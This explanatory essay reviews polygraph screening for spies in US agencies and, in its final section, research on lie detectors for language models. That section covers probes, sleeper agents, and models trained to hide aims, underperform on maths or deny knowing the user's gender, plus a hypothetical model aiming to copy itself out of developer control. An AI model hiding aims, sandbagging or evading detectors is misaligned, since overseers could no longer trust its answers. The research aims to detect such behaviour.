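Very little of this was espionage. According to the 1999 report, most of the information concerned classified material taken home and unauthorised foreign contacts. None of the selected cases described in the two reports, eleven in 1993 and six in 1999, is an admission of spying for a foreign service. One man in the 1993 report had told his wife and a group that believed in witchcraft about his secret projects. Another had failed to report occasional contact with a member of a foreign intelligence service whom he had met on a joint exercise.

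The case in the 1999 report that comes closest to a spy is an examinee who reacted to a question about a secret relationship with a foreign intelligence service. Over five days of interviews and tests, the examinee admitted security violations but denied any unauthorised work for such a service. The examinee kept reacting, and the examiners referred the matter for investigation. The charts alone could not show whether the examinee was a spy who refused to confess or an honest person with an unusual career in intelligence.

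In 1999, 201 people reacted, gave an inconclusive result or disclosed something of substance. Of these, 187 kept their standing, 13 had cases still open, and one lost or failed to gain access. The report's examples include two refusals, so its total may be incomplete. Since the department cleared nearly everyone who made an admission, most of the admissions can't have been very serious.

These figures leave out the National Security Agency, whose results went into a classified annex, and the CIA's tests of its own applicants. Both agencies used the full-scope test, which produces far more admissions. The Joint Security Commission cited a 1991 study in which polygraph testing turned up damaging information in 70 per cent of the cases where agencies used it. The commission also found that questions about crime and drugs had always produced the most such information. That probably explains much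 of the gap between 70 per cent and the Defense Department's 2 to 4 per cent, although the department had also vetted its people before testing them.

Sullivan reports similar results at the CIA. When he joined in 1968, his chief told him that 8 per cent of applicants who took the test were turned away, 92 per cent of them because of information from the polygraph. The polygraph therefore led to the rejection of about seven in every hundred applicants tested. In 1993 an applicant who had been a New York state trooper admitted that he had falsified evidence in a murder case. In 1996 a probationary employee admitted that he had taken part in a bank robbery between passing his first test and starting work.

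An employer has good reason to want to know what applicants admit during polygraph tests. Anthony Lapham, a member of the Joint Security Commission who wrote a separate statement, argued that critics hold the polygraph to a standard that no other check meets. Applicants can also lie on application forms and in interviews, while an admission is usually reliable. Lapham said agencies had moved the polygraph to the start of the hiring process because applicants too often passed a full background investigation and then disqualified themselves during the test.

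This is a strong argument for using the test to learn about drug use and theft, but a weaker one for using it to protect against foreign agents, who may have no crimes to confess except the one they were recruited to commit. Sullivan's chief also told him that the CIA had never rejected an applicant or dismissed an employee over a polygraph unless the person admitted something disqualifying. The chief thought it better to let ten dishonest people through than to accuse one honest person. Under that policy, a spy who failed the test could still be hired if they admitted nothing.

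The CIA later became harsher, and Sullivan writes that more people lost clearances without admitting anything. The Joint Security Commission wanted agencies to look for independent evidence before they rejected anyone over a polygraph chart. This protects honest people, but the result then often depends on whether investigators find other evidence. If a spy was recruited before being hired, the earlier background check may already have found nothing.

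### A useful test need not be accurate

The National Research Council separated the polygraph's *validity*, meaning how well it distinguishes lies from truth, from its *utility*, meaning benefits such as admissions and deterrence. It accepted that there was plenty of anecdotal evidence of admissions. But people confess when they believe that the test will probably expose a lie and that exposure would have serious consequences for them. Any machine would draw admissions and deter some people for as long as they believed it worked.

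Psychologists have tried something like this with the *bogus pipeline*, an inert machine that the subject believes is a lie detector. The council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with a fake one. That doesn't prove the two are equally effective, because the council also found no direct scientific evidence on the polygraph's utility. But it means a long list of confessions is weak evidence of how accurate the charts are.

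Lapham saw the same problem and asked whether the promise of detection was "an empty threat". He believed it was not, because he thought the test was probably much closer in accuracy to a blood test than to a coin toss, though he described himself as a non-expert. The rest of the commission was more doubtful. They thought that without proven validity the process looked more like trickery, but still recommended keeping it because it was so productive.

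Validity and utility are connected over time, because unfounded belief in the test is hard to maintain. The council expected evidence of poor validity to eventually undermine the test's utility. Sullivan, who still considers a properly run polygraph valid, writes that the CIA's test similarly lost much of its credibility and became less effective as examiners failed more honest people.

### Spies who stayed away

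Most of the evidence for deterrence is what caught spies later said or what officials reported about them. In its 2005 report on Montes, the Department of Defense Inspector General said that four other spies would not have applied for posts that required the counterintelligence-scope test, because they feared it would expose them. The four were Jonathan Pollard, a Navy analyst who spied for Israel, and Glenn Souther, James Hall and Ronald Pelton, who spied for the Soviet bloc. The text just before this passage, which may have given the source, is redacted. Souther defected before the FBI could arrest him, so it is unclear how anyone learned what he feared.

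The DCI Security Committee also said that the polygraph, or the threat of it, kept Christopher Boyce from seeking a post at a highly sensitive installation and David Barnett, a former CIA officer, from trying to rejoin the agency. It also cited Geoffrey Prime, who spied for the Soviet Union inside the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Prime conceded that a polygraph would have deterred him from joining or exposed him once he was there.

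Prime's statement is the most relevant, because he was already working for the Soviets when he joined GCHQ. Barnett sold secrets to Moscow after leaving the CIA, so he too would have been a pre-recruited agent if he had returned. The other five became spies after joining the government or, in Boyce's case, a defence contractor. Their fear of the test is believable, but they had not planned their careers around help from an intelligence service.

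The Defense Department's report for fiscal 1993 makes a broader claim, that most convicted spies in recorded interviews said they would not have spied, or would not have taken the job, if they had faced a polygraph. The report doesn't give the number interviewed. A prisoner can also easily claim he would have acted differently, especially to officials who would like to hear it. The interviews leave out every spy who was never caught, including any who passed the test without much worry.

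The same report says that because the polygraph is such an effective deterrent, it is "not surprising" that so few examinees prove deceptive. But an agency would also see few failures if spies were rare to begin with, or if they were passing the test. If officials count catching a spy as proof that the test detects spies, and catching none as proof that it deters them, no result could count against the test.

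The prospect of a polygraph clearly didn't deter some spies. Ames took two while working for Moscow. Shriver applied to the CIA, which tests its applicants, and so did the Soviet-bloc agent whom Sullivan's colleague caught. The five applicants in the 1984 paper also went ahead with a test, and each is evidence both that the polygraph can detect a pre-recruited agent and that having to take one doesn't keep all such agents away.

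Even when the test deters a spy, the spy may work elsewhere. Boyce avoided the most sensitive installation but still passed secrets to the Soviets from his job at the aerospace company TRW. In 1994 the Joint Security Commission counted about 40,000 contractors who had never taken a polygraph but had access to secrets at the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites. Lapham said that the State Department, White House national security officials and the staff of congressional intelligence committees had no polygraph screening, although many of them saw equally sensitive material.

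Montes, who knew that the DIA did not test applicants, fits this pattern. Perhaps she feared the polygraph and would never have applied to the CIA. Or she may have chosen the easier of two ways in, or not thought about the test at all. If fear guided her, it kept her out of the CIA, but Cuba still got an agent in the DIA, and fear did not make her resign before her 1994 test.

The Inspector General recommended testing DIA applicants for jobs with access to top secret material, which would have prevented spies from avoiding the polygraph by applying for those jobs. Testing every applicant for every sensitive post would leave spies who are afraid of the test with fewer places to apply, but it would do less to stop those who are not afraid of it.

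### Whether a briefed agent would still believe in the test

A foreign service can tell its agents that the polygraph makes mistakes, and perhaps that others have passed it. The Joint Security Commission doubted that the test would work as well on someone who did not believe in it, and saw nothing to stop a "practiced deceiver" from passing. It cited a 1988 study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that found circumstantial evidence for this view. Lapham supported the test but accepted that a trained foreign agent might pass it.

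The records show that an agent can have contact with a foreign service and still believe in the test. The translator who had a secret channel to a Soviet-bloc service had signed a promise never to reveal it, but he told his examiner about it. It is unclear from the summary whether anyone had prepared him for a polygraph. Sullivan believed that in 1979 only Czechoslovak intelligence trained its agents to beat the test. If he was right, most foreign agents who confessed in that period had probably had no such training, so their confessions are a poor guide to how a trained agent would behave.

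Agents trained by Czechoslovakia are a better comparison, but the evidence about them is thin and mixed. Sullivan says he caught one, while Koecher, who practised in Prague, reportedly passed. Neither account shows what the agent believed about the polygraph when he took the test. A trained agent might know that the test is unreliable and still fear that it would catch him.

The National Research Council's review has been public since 2003, so an agent no longer needs a foreign service to learn about the test's weaknesses. Honest applicants and people hiding drug use or theft can read it too, so the admissions that agencies value may also become harder to get. The Defense Department's admission rate was lower in 1999 than in 1993, but both years came before the review, and two years' figures are too few to show a trend.

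## What agencies did after the review, and the alternatives

Six months after the National Academies review came out, the Energy Department, which had paid for it, proposed to keep testing its staff as before. Over the next three years, it instead ended most of its routine screening. The Defense Department expanded its screening after the Montes case.

### The Energy Department's retreat

Before 1999 the Energy Department used the polygraph only to investigate particular events. It began screening after intelligence suggested that China had stolen secrets from its nuclear weapons laboratories. In December 1999 the Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, said that testing about 800 people would be enough. Congress responded the next year by extending the requirement to about 20,000. The figures below come from two editions of the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department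 of Energy* (Cumming 2003; CRS 2009).

| Date | Step | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | First screening programme | About 800 |
| August 1999 | Department proposes adding contractors | 3,000 |
| October 1999 | Congress makes testing compulsory | 13,000 |
| October 2000 | Congress adds more categories | About 20,000 |
| July 2003 | Programme in practice, without double counting | About 16,000 |
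| September 2003 | Deputy secretary's plan | About 4,500, plus random tests from a pool of 6,000 |
| 2006 | Final rule | 2,000 to 2,500 expected in 2006–07 |

In April 2003 the Department of Energy explained in its *Polygraph Examination Regulations* (2003) why it wanted to keep the test. It said Congress had ordered a polygraph programme designed to minimise leaks of classified information, so preventing leaks had to come before sparing honest staff. The department also pointed out that even a lenient test would identify some deceptive people, and it did not want to miss them. With the country at war in Iraq over weapons of mass destruction, it also did not want to seem to be relaxing its controls on nuclear secrets.

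The department could fairly say that Congress had already decided how to weigh leaks against false accusations. But Senator Jeff Bingaman, whose committee oversaw the department, warned that false confidence in the test "can be the real danger to national security".

The department relied on the review's fallback advice that an agency that insists on screening should use a bad result only as a reason to investigate further. Its rules already forbade it to punish anyone on a polygraph result alone. This protects loyal employees who fail the test but does not help catch a spy who passes.

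Most of the public comments on the Department of Energy's April proposal were critical. The department's *DOE Issues Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking On Polygraph Use* (2003) reports that 97.1 per cent of responses to a voluntary staff survey in fiscal 2003 were favourable. But people answered the survey at the end of their polygraph session, which gave them good reason to be polite. In 2000 an expert panel working for the House intelligence committee had found that many laboratory staff had a "very negative" attitude to the test.

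### The Senate hearing

On 4 September 2003 Kyle McSlarrow, the deputy energy secretary, told senators that he was recommending large cuts to the department's polygraph testing (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *DOE Polygraph Program*, 2003). He accepted many of the review's criticisms and called the matter one of the hardest policy questions he had faced. He proposed compulsory tests only for people with regular access to the most sensitive information. Others with less access would face random tests, which the review had thought a better deterrent than predictable ones.

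McSlarrow still wanted some screening because other agencies had told him it worked. He had read their classified summaries, and he said the test had exposed applicants whom foreign governments had directed to seek government jobs. These would be pre-recruited agents, but his prepared statement gives no names, numbers, or account of how the agencies confirmed the cases.

McSlarrow compared a failed polygraph to an anonymous tip. Many tips are mistaken or malicious, but investigators follow them up because some are true. This is a reasonable defence of how the department treated people who failed. The comparison is less useful for people who pass, since nobody regards the absence of an anonymous tip as evidence of loyalty. He acknowledged that passing a polygraph, like passing a background check, meant only that the agency had found nothing.

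The department's Accelerated Access Authorization Program came close to the mistake he described. It gave some people interim clearances partly because they had passed a polygraph, before investigators had finished their background checks. A false negative could give a pre-recruited agent early access to secrets. McSlarrow ordered a review. The department later concluded that the programme had enough other safeguards, including drug tests, psychological screening and a credit check, and kept using the polygraph in it.

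Testing fewer people reduces false accusations, but it doesn't make a failed test better evidence of spying. Bingaman applied the review's strict threshold to 20,000 employees and estimated that about 3,000 innocent people would come under suspicion, equal to almost half the population of the Los Alamos laboratory. With 4,500 employees, there would be about 720. But if spies are equally rare in the smaller group, the share of people failing who are spies stays the same. That share would rise only if foreign services had concentrated their agents among the people with the most access, which is plausible but hasn't been measured. McSlarrow's better argument was that the department should accept the test's harms only where a leak would do the most damage.

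### The 2006 rule

The department proposed a version of McSlarrow's plan in January 2005 and received comments from ten sources, only one of which supported its reliance on the polygraph. Some critics wanted the department to abandon the test altogether. The department replied that it had no power to do so, because Congress had ordered a polygraph programme knowing that the science was disputed.

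The final rule, which the department published in September 2006, nevertheless went further than McSlarrow had proposed. According to the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), counterintelligence staff would review the files of applicants for certain high-risk posts, and of the people in those posts every five years. They would require a polygraph only if:

- the review raised an unresolved question about foreign links;
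- another agency required the test for shared work;
- another agency asked for it before accepting an employee on loan;
- a random draw picked the employee;
- the department was investigating a specific incident.

This rule is much fairer to honest staff, but it can miss agents recruited before they were hired. An applicant whose file shows no suspicious foreign link can start work without a polygraph, because the random draw covers only existing employees. Montes might well have done so, since her early vetting found nothing that tied her to Cuba.

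Random testing might reach such an agent later. The department said it would test the smallest reasonable share of the pool. If that share were 5 per cent a year, someone who stayed for 16 years, as Montes did at the DIA, would have a 56 per cent chance of taking at least one test, and would still have to fail one for the testing to detect them.

### The Defense Department after Montes

The House intelligence committee asked the Defense Department's Inspector General to review the Montes case in August 2003, a week before McSlarrow testified. The review took nearly two years and drew on more than 250,000 pages of documents. While the Energy Department was looking for people it could stop testing, the Inspector General wanted the DIA to test applicants for top secret posts, because Montes had joined without taking a polygraph.

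The Department of Defense Inspector General also urged defence officials to keep working with Congress to change the department's polygraph law, and then to update the department's internal rules. The officials who commented on the draft agreed with every recommendation, including the one to keep screening charts for at least 35 years. Storing charts is cheap, but testing applicants is harder to justify from this case alone, because Montes passed the one test the DIA gave her.

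Another recommendation was for a joint study of how agencies share information about suspected spies. The Inspector General had experienced this problem directly. The Justice Department's classified report on the FBI spy Robert Hanssen was supposed to serve as a model for the Montes review, but the Inspector General repeatedly asked to read it without success.

In 2008 the Pentagon increased the number of counterintelligence screening tests and, for the first time, hired outside contractors to conduct some of them, according to an Associated Press report cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon also planned to issue hand-held lie detectors to troops in Afghanistan. Stephen Fienberg, who had chaired the National Academies committee, called this "a mockery of what we advocated".

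### Current rules and the hunt for leakers

The Energy Department's programme still had a legal basis in August 2026, because the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the part on counterintelligence evaluations, including polygraphs. The 2020 directive on vetting also keeps the counterintelligence-scope polygraph test for the wider executive branch. The government has therefore continued polygraph screening for more than two decades after the review advised against relying on it.

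Testing to find a leaker differs from screening, even with the same examiner and machine, because the agency knows that someone disclosed a particular document and may know who had access to it. Suppose that 20 people had access and one of them leaked it. If the test catches 80 per cent of liars and fails 16 per cent of honest people, about one in five of those who fail will be the leaker. In the review's imaginary workforce, with the same error rates, about one in 200 of those who failed was a spy.

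An agency loses this advantage if it has no list of suspects and asks everyone about contact with journalists. It is then screening again, with the same vague questions and many more innocent people. A leak inquiry is also a poor way to find a spy, because a foreign agent who had nothing to do with the leak can truthfully deny it and pass.

### Is there an alternative?

The National Academies review covered measurements of brain activity, facial expression, voice and demeanour, and found that none had outperformed the polygraph or was likely to replace it for screening soon. This partly supports the polygraph's defenders, who often argue that it is still the best tool available for detecting deception. But being the best of several weak tests is little reason to use the polygraph, and an agency doesn't have to use a lie detector at all.

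Congress set aside $500,000 for a study of new ways to assess people in security evaluations. The National Science Foundation and the White House science office held workshops and reported in September 2006. They found little theory to explain how human reactions are linked to deception, and no standard procedure for comparing techniques. They wanted more data on real security breaches and thought the polygraph had some value as a deterrent. They did not recommend which agencies should support future research, although Congress had asked them to.

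### Testing for recognition

In a *concealed information test*, an examiner looks for signs that a person recognises facts that only a guilty person should know. For example, the examiner might read a burglary suspect five possible points of entry and look for the strongest reaction. An innocent person has no reason to react more strongly to the correct answer.

The risk to innocent people is therefore easier to calculate than in an ordinary polygraph test. With five choices, someone who knows nothing has a one-in-five chance of reacting most strongly to the right answer. With six such questions, the chance of doing so on at least four is about 1.7 per cent, and on all six it is one in 15,625. These figures assume that the details have stayed secret and that the wrong answers are as striking as the right one.

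The obstacle in screening is that the examiner doesn't know the correct answer to put on the list. To test whether an applicant recognizes a foreign handler's name, the agency has to know the name, in which case it would already have a lead. Reading out a list of countries to see which gets a reaction would not solve the problem, because an analyst who works on Cuba all day may react to "Cuba" whether or not she works for its government.

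The test becomes more useful once a defector or an intercepted message has supplied a few details, but only if innocent colleagues do not know them. By 1998 the FBI believed that the unidentified Cuban agent had visited Guantanamo, but so had many loyal officials. In a leak inquiry, everyone with authorised access to the document would recognise its contents, so the examiner would need a fact about the leak itself, such as where the leaker handed the document over.

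### Brain scans, eye tracking and automated scoring

Brain imaging and eye tracking use different sensors from the polygraph, but their results still have to be interpreted. A reaction in the brain might reflect deception, fear of a false accusation or the effort of remembering. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019), a critique of a European project to detect lies at borders, argues that studies of such tools often involve too few people to support strong claims about accuracy. It is a hostile source, and it puts the polygraph's accuracy closer to chance than the National Academies did, but simple arithmetic supports its point about sample size.

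Suppose an agency wanted its new tool to be right about at least half of the people it flagged as spies. In a workforce of 10,000 with ten spies, a tool that caught eight of them could wrongly flag no more than eight loyal employees, or 0.08 per cent of those who were loyal. The polygraph at the review's strict threshold wrongly flagged 1,598. If researchers tested the new tool on 30 honest volunteers and it made no mistakes, its true error rate could still be as high as 10 per cent. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.08 per cent, they would need to test about 3,750 honest volunteers without a single error.

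They would also need to test it on people who had prepared to conceal something. Without that test, an agency could only guess how often it would clear such people, which is the error that matters most with a spy recruited before being hired.

Supporters of automated scoring say that computers remove the errors and biases of examiners who score charts by hand. This could be an improvement, given how much the interpreters in the 1981 experiment disagreed over the same charts. But a program can't detect a reaction that the spy never had, or undo a hostile or friendly examiner's effect on the session.

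Other programs analyse video of a person's face. According to *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023), polygraphs and automated methods are both clearly better than chance at detecting lies, while people judging unaided are not. In real life, though, both methods can only indicate that someone may be lying. A video tool would therefore be another source of leads, and an agency would have to investigate the many honest people it flagged.

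### Looking for acts instead of lies

Some critics would replace polygraph screening with closer checks of financial and travel records and more frequent reinvestigations. Agencies can also continuously monitor what staff search for, copy and print. This monitoring doesn't depend on how a spy feels about lying, because a spy who is useful to a foreign service has to obtain information and pass it on, and both may leave traces.

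Monitoring suffers from the same base-rate problem as the polygraph, because honest people also work late, travel abroad and open the wrong file. But an alert about a document identifies the user, the file and the time, so an investigator can ask whether the person's job required opening it. In Aragoncillo's case, the FBI had computer searches it could check. After a failed polygraph, an investigator has only a topic that produced a reaction.

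Agents recruited before they were hired are also hard to detect through monitoring. A system that looks for changes in behaviour may find none, because the agent has been spying since the first day and the system's baseline includes that behaviour. Comparing the agent with colleagues in similar jobs would work better. Financial checks would have found little on Montes, who did not spy for money. Workplace monitoring could not have detected her meetings with her handlers, which took place away from the office.

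Records of her actions were still more useful than records of her statements. If the military had kept its records of flights to Guantanamo longer, they would probably have been more useful to the FBI's search than her polygraph charts.

An agency can also limit what any one person can do. McSlarrow said the Energy Department was dividing up its computer administrators' duties and introducing two-person rules, under which one employee can't carry out a sensitive action alone. These controls work even if no one has identified the spy, but they are much less effective against an analyst who reads only what her job requires and remembers it.

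## Experiments with lie detectors for language models

During training, a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, may acquire an aim its developers did not intend. If the finished model conceals that aim, its examiners face much the same problem as the DIA did with Montes, because the secret existed before the first test.

Developers would like to cite a lie detector's clean result in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketched one such argument in *Did you lie?*. It might conclude that the chance that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control is less than 5 per cent. The argument would depend on the detector's false-negative rate, and on the assumption that the rate measured in experiments also holds for the model being deployed.

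Cooney and his co-authors call this the "strong hope" for lie detectors. Their "weak hope" is that a detector could be useful as one auditing tool among several, even if it responded to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying. The weak hope resembles the agencies' practice of treating a failed polygraph as a lead, while the strong hope also requires a pass to be evidence of honesty.

The polygraph's history suggests four questions to ask about each experiment:

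- Did the model have something to conceal before the test began?
- Did the researchers know which answers were lies without relying on the detector?
- How many lies did the detector miss at a false-positive rate that people could tolerate?
- Would it miss the same model again?

### What the detectors measure

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, which changes from one layer to the next. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers. They record the numbers while the model produces honest and dishonest answers, and an algorithm finds the weights that best separate the two. To score a new answer, the probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and classifies the answer as a lie if the total is above a set threshold.

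Researchers often set that threshold using ordinary conversations, for example so that the probe flags 1 per cent of harmless answers. The polygraph's comparison questions serve a similar purpose, but examiners ask them in the same session as the relevant questions.

Other detectors use only the model's answers. In the simplest version, a second model reads the transcript and judges whether the first one lied. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and the judge can read that too. Another method is to ask the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and look for a telltale pattern in how strongly it leans towards yes or no.

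Cooney's team also combined the two approaches in the Did-You-Lie probe. It asks the model whether it has just lied, but scores the model's internal numbers as it replies, so the probe may still detect a lie that the model denies.

Most of this research defines a lie as a statement the model believes is false, but it is hard to say what a program believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) treats a model as having a belief to the extent that this assumption helps people predict its behaviour.

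### Models told to lie

The easiest way to get a lie from a model is to ask for one. For *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues gave a model the same factual statements after telling it to be honest and after telling it to be dishonest, and trained a probe to distinguish the two situations. They then tested probes on invented scenarios, including one in which the model plays a trading bot that may act on an illegal tip and then has to explain the trade to its boss.

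They reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers while flagging 1 per cent of ordinary ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code had set the threshold from the scores of individual words and word fragments instead of whole answers. After they corrected the threshold, the same probe caught 73 per cent of the lies in a set of role-playing scenes, down from 96 per cent.

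*AgentDecept* (2026) tests models that use software tools to carry out tasks and shows an even larger gap between the probes' scores and their usefulness. The figures below give the accuracy index used in the polygraph studies and the share of deceptive task records that the probes caught.

| Target | Accuracy index | Honest turns flagged | Deceptive records caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 2% | 56.8% |
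| Falsification | 0.979 | 1% | 18.9% |
| Falsification, concealment or equivocation | 0.943 | 2% | 35.9% |

An index of 0.979 is far above the polygraph's laboratory median of 0.86. Under the bell-curve model that the National Research Council used, a probe with this index would catch about 70 per cent of lies while flagging 1 per cent of honest cases. The probe actually caught 19 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because the test counts lies per record but false alarms per turn, but the index is still a poor guide to a detector's performance at a strict threshold.

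Even a 2 per cent false-alarm rate may be too high. If errors on different turns are independent, a third of honest tasks lasting 20 turns would contain at least one false alarm. Another limitation is that the researchers replayed records of Gemini, a Google model, through a different model and probed that one. The second model's internal numbers can show that a record looks deceptive, but not what was going on inside Gemini.

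Cooney's team ran the broadest test of lying on request, trying four detectors on 31 models of widely different sizes. They used trivia questions that each model answered correctly when nobody asked it to lie. Half of the instructions to lie also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. All four detectors did better on more capable models, which is encouraging because people worry most about the most capable ones.

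These experiments have good ground truth because the researchers know which models they told to lie and can check what a model answers without the instruction, much as a psychologist knows which volunteers committed the mock crime. But the model has nothing to conceal until it reads the instruction, a moment before the test, whereas Koecher had been a Czechoslovak agent for years before the CIA tested him.

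### What a probe may be reacting to

A probe may also learn to recognise the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by asking three models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Half of the 8,916 answers collected were true ones that the models gave as ordinary assistants, and half were false ones that they gave in character.

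The researchers tested eight earlier probes, most of which separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well. But all of the false answers and none of the true ones came after an instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore put both kinds of answer after the same instruction and ran the probes again. They also built a test in which the false answer obeyed a formatting rule and the true answer broke it. For example, a model asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets would reply either "[11]" or "(13)".

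The table gives accuracy indexes for some of the probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A figure near 0 means the probe ranked nearly all the true answers as more deceptive than the false ones.

| Probe | Different instructions | Same instruction | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
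| Did-You-Lie | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Von Klinski's new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Many of the probes seem to detect disobedience as well as lying. In their training examples, lying usually coincided with something else, such as breaking a rule or giving an unlikely answer, and the probes learned to detect both. The polygraph has a similar weakness, since no bodily reaction occurs only in liars.

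The new probe did well because its training examples separated obedience from honesty by including questions where the instructions demanded a wrong answer. Its perfect score on the formatting test is less impressive because the researchers had designed the training to remove that confusion, and they expect that others remain. On one of the other models, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all three of their tests for known confusions almost perfectly but still scored 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same instruction, for reasons nobody has identified.

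Whether these were failures to detect lies is also debatable. Von Klinski and colleagues counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model was playing a part. They chose this definition because a false answer can harm a user whatever the reason for it. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would be wrong by this definition, but might be right by another definition of lying.

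Better training examples may solve some of these problems. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, traced the fragility of probes on Google's Gemma 3 models to the probes' narrow training data. Probes trained on a wider range of styles reached an average accuracy index of about 0.98 on styles absent from their training data. But a new style is a smaller change than going from a model that lies on request to one that hides an aim it acquired in training.

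Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, had less success. They trained detectors on lies that open-source models had produced themselves. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the trained detectors barely beat detectors that were only prompted. Larger prompted models often beat the trained detectors.

### Models that had a secret before the test

The first well-known attempt to probe models that already had something hidden in them dates from 2024. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had trained "sleeper agents" that behaved normally until a trigger in the text made them do something harmful, such as write insecure code. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, its researchers built a probe from the difference between a model's internal numbers when it answered yes and no to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?"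 The probe's accuracy index was above 0.99, although the researchers built it without any information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

The detector seemed able to find a planted agent without knowing its mission. Anthropic explained that detection was easy because the models' internal numbers differed strongly and simply depending on whether a text would set off the bad behaviour. Smith and colleagues doubt that such a model is deceiving anyone strategically, since it may only be carrying out a conditioned reflex. When von Klinski's team tried a similar yes-or-no probe on their role-playing models, it scored 0.55, little better than guessing. Their task was different, so this result doesn't refute the original one, but it suggests that the method's success depended on the kind of model.

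*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) combined lies told on request with lies from models that researchers had trained to conceal something. One group, for example, acted as if they knew the user's gender but denied knowing it when asked. According to Cooney's team, both the linear probe and the unrelated-questions method performed close to chance in many settings.

Cooney and his co-authors then built 13 models from Alibaba's Qwen models. They wrote a description of each hidden behaviour, collected answers that a model gave while following it, and trained the model on those answers with the description removed. The test prompts therefore contained no instruction to lie. One of the models underperformed on mathematics questions in English. Another assumed that the user was a woman and translated "I went to the bakery" into French with feminine endings, but denied having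 any information about the user's gender.

In the next table, *balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to conceal | Accuracy index, told to lie | Accuracy index, trained to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
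| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The team also checked whether the training or the type of lie had caused the drop. They told a model that had not been trained to keep the secret to hide its knowledge of the user's gender. The linear probe and the unrelated questions were still near chance, so they could not detect this type of lie in either case. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model and did much worse on the model trained to keep the secret. This is the most direct evidence so far that a detector can work on a subject told to hide something during the session but fail on one that was already hiding it beforehand.

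The thresholds came from ordinary conversations, in which the detectors flagged 1 per cent of answers. If they also flagged 1 per cent of the honest answers in this experiment, the Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy of 0.65 would mean it caught about 31 per cent of the lies, and the linear probe's 0.52 would mean it caught about 5 per cent.

Nobody has measured how common hidden aims are in models, just as nobody has measured how common spies are, so a developer has to start from an estimate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a particular hidden aim. A clean result from a detector that catches 31 per cent of such models would lower this to about 15 per cent. To bring it below the 5 per cent in the safety argument, the detector would have to catch about 80 per cent of them. A developer who started at 3 per cent could make the same claim without running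 the test.

### How researchers know that a model is lying

The fourth detector in the experiment, a judge that read the models' reasoning, did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had used the same reasoning to decide which answers were lies. They discarded any answer where the chain of thought showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, so a reader of the reasoning had a good chance of spotting each remaining lie. Police studies of the polygraph have the same flaw when they count only suspects who confessed. Cooney's team acknowledge the bias, which leaves the judge's true accuracy unknown.

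The labels for the other three detectors are more independent. The researchers also checked that the beliefs influenced behaviour outside the training examples. On new tasks where gender mattered but nobody asked about it, the two versions of the gender models acted on the intended belief in 60 and 78 per cent of cases. On 94 per cent of new questions, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming. This is decent evidence that something like a belief was present, though not in every answer.

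Many earlier experiments have weaker labels. One part of *Liars' Bench*, described in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), sensibly counts an answer as a lie if the researchers told the model to deceive and it got a question wrong that it otherwise gets right. Another part relies on multiple-choice questions about dangerous science, where a model might give a wrong answer to avoid helping someone do harm. When Cooney's team ran an automated check on one model's answers, the results differed from the answer key for 34 per cent of the supposed lies and 13 per cent of the supposedly honest answers, so some of the "lies" may have been correct answers to questions with errors in the key.

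Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, doubt that current experiments contain the right kind of lie at all.

Some researchers distinguish deception that is a learned reflex from deception that is strategic. A dog that only wants to play may whine at the door because it has learned that whining gets it outside, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the other players will think. A safety case has to rule out strategic deception, but many experiments may contain only the reflexive kind.

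Role-play makes it even harder to label a response as a lie. One widely used honesty test asks the model to play a secret service agent reassuring the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions describing its own ramrod posture. It may have treated the request as a writing exercise, in which case it was acting rather than lying. An instruction can also change what a model believes instead of making it lie. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it kept to this identity so firmly that they thought it might "believe" it.

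Asking a model about its hidden aims doesn't solve the problem, because models also produce false confessions. Cooney's team asked the standard version of Llama 3.3 70B, which has no known hidden objective, 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden aims. It wrongly answered yes to four, including one about whether it had a hidden objective. Many of the earlier experiments used this model.

### Audits of whole models

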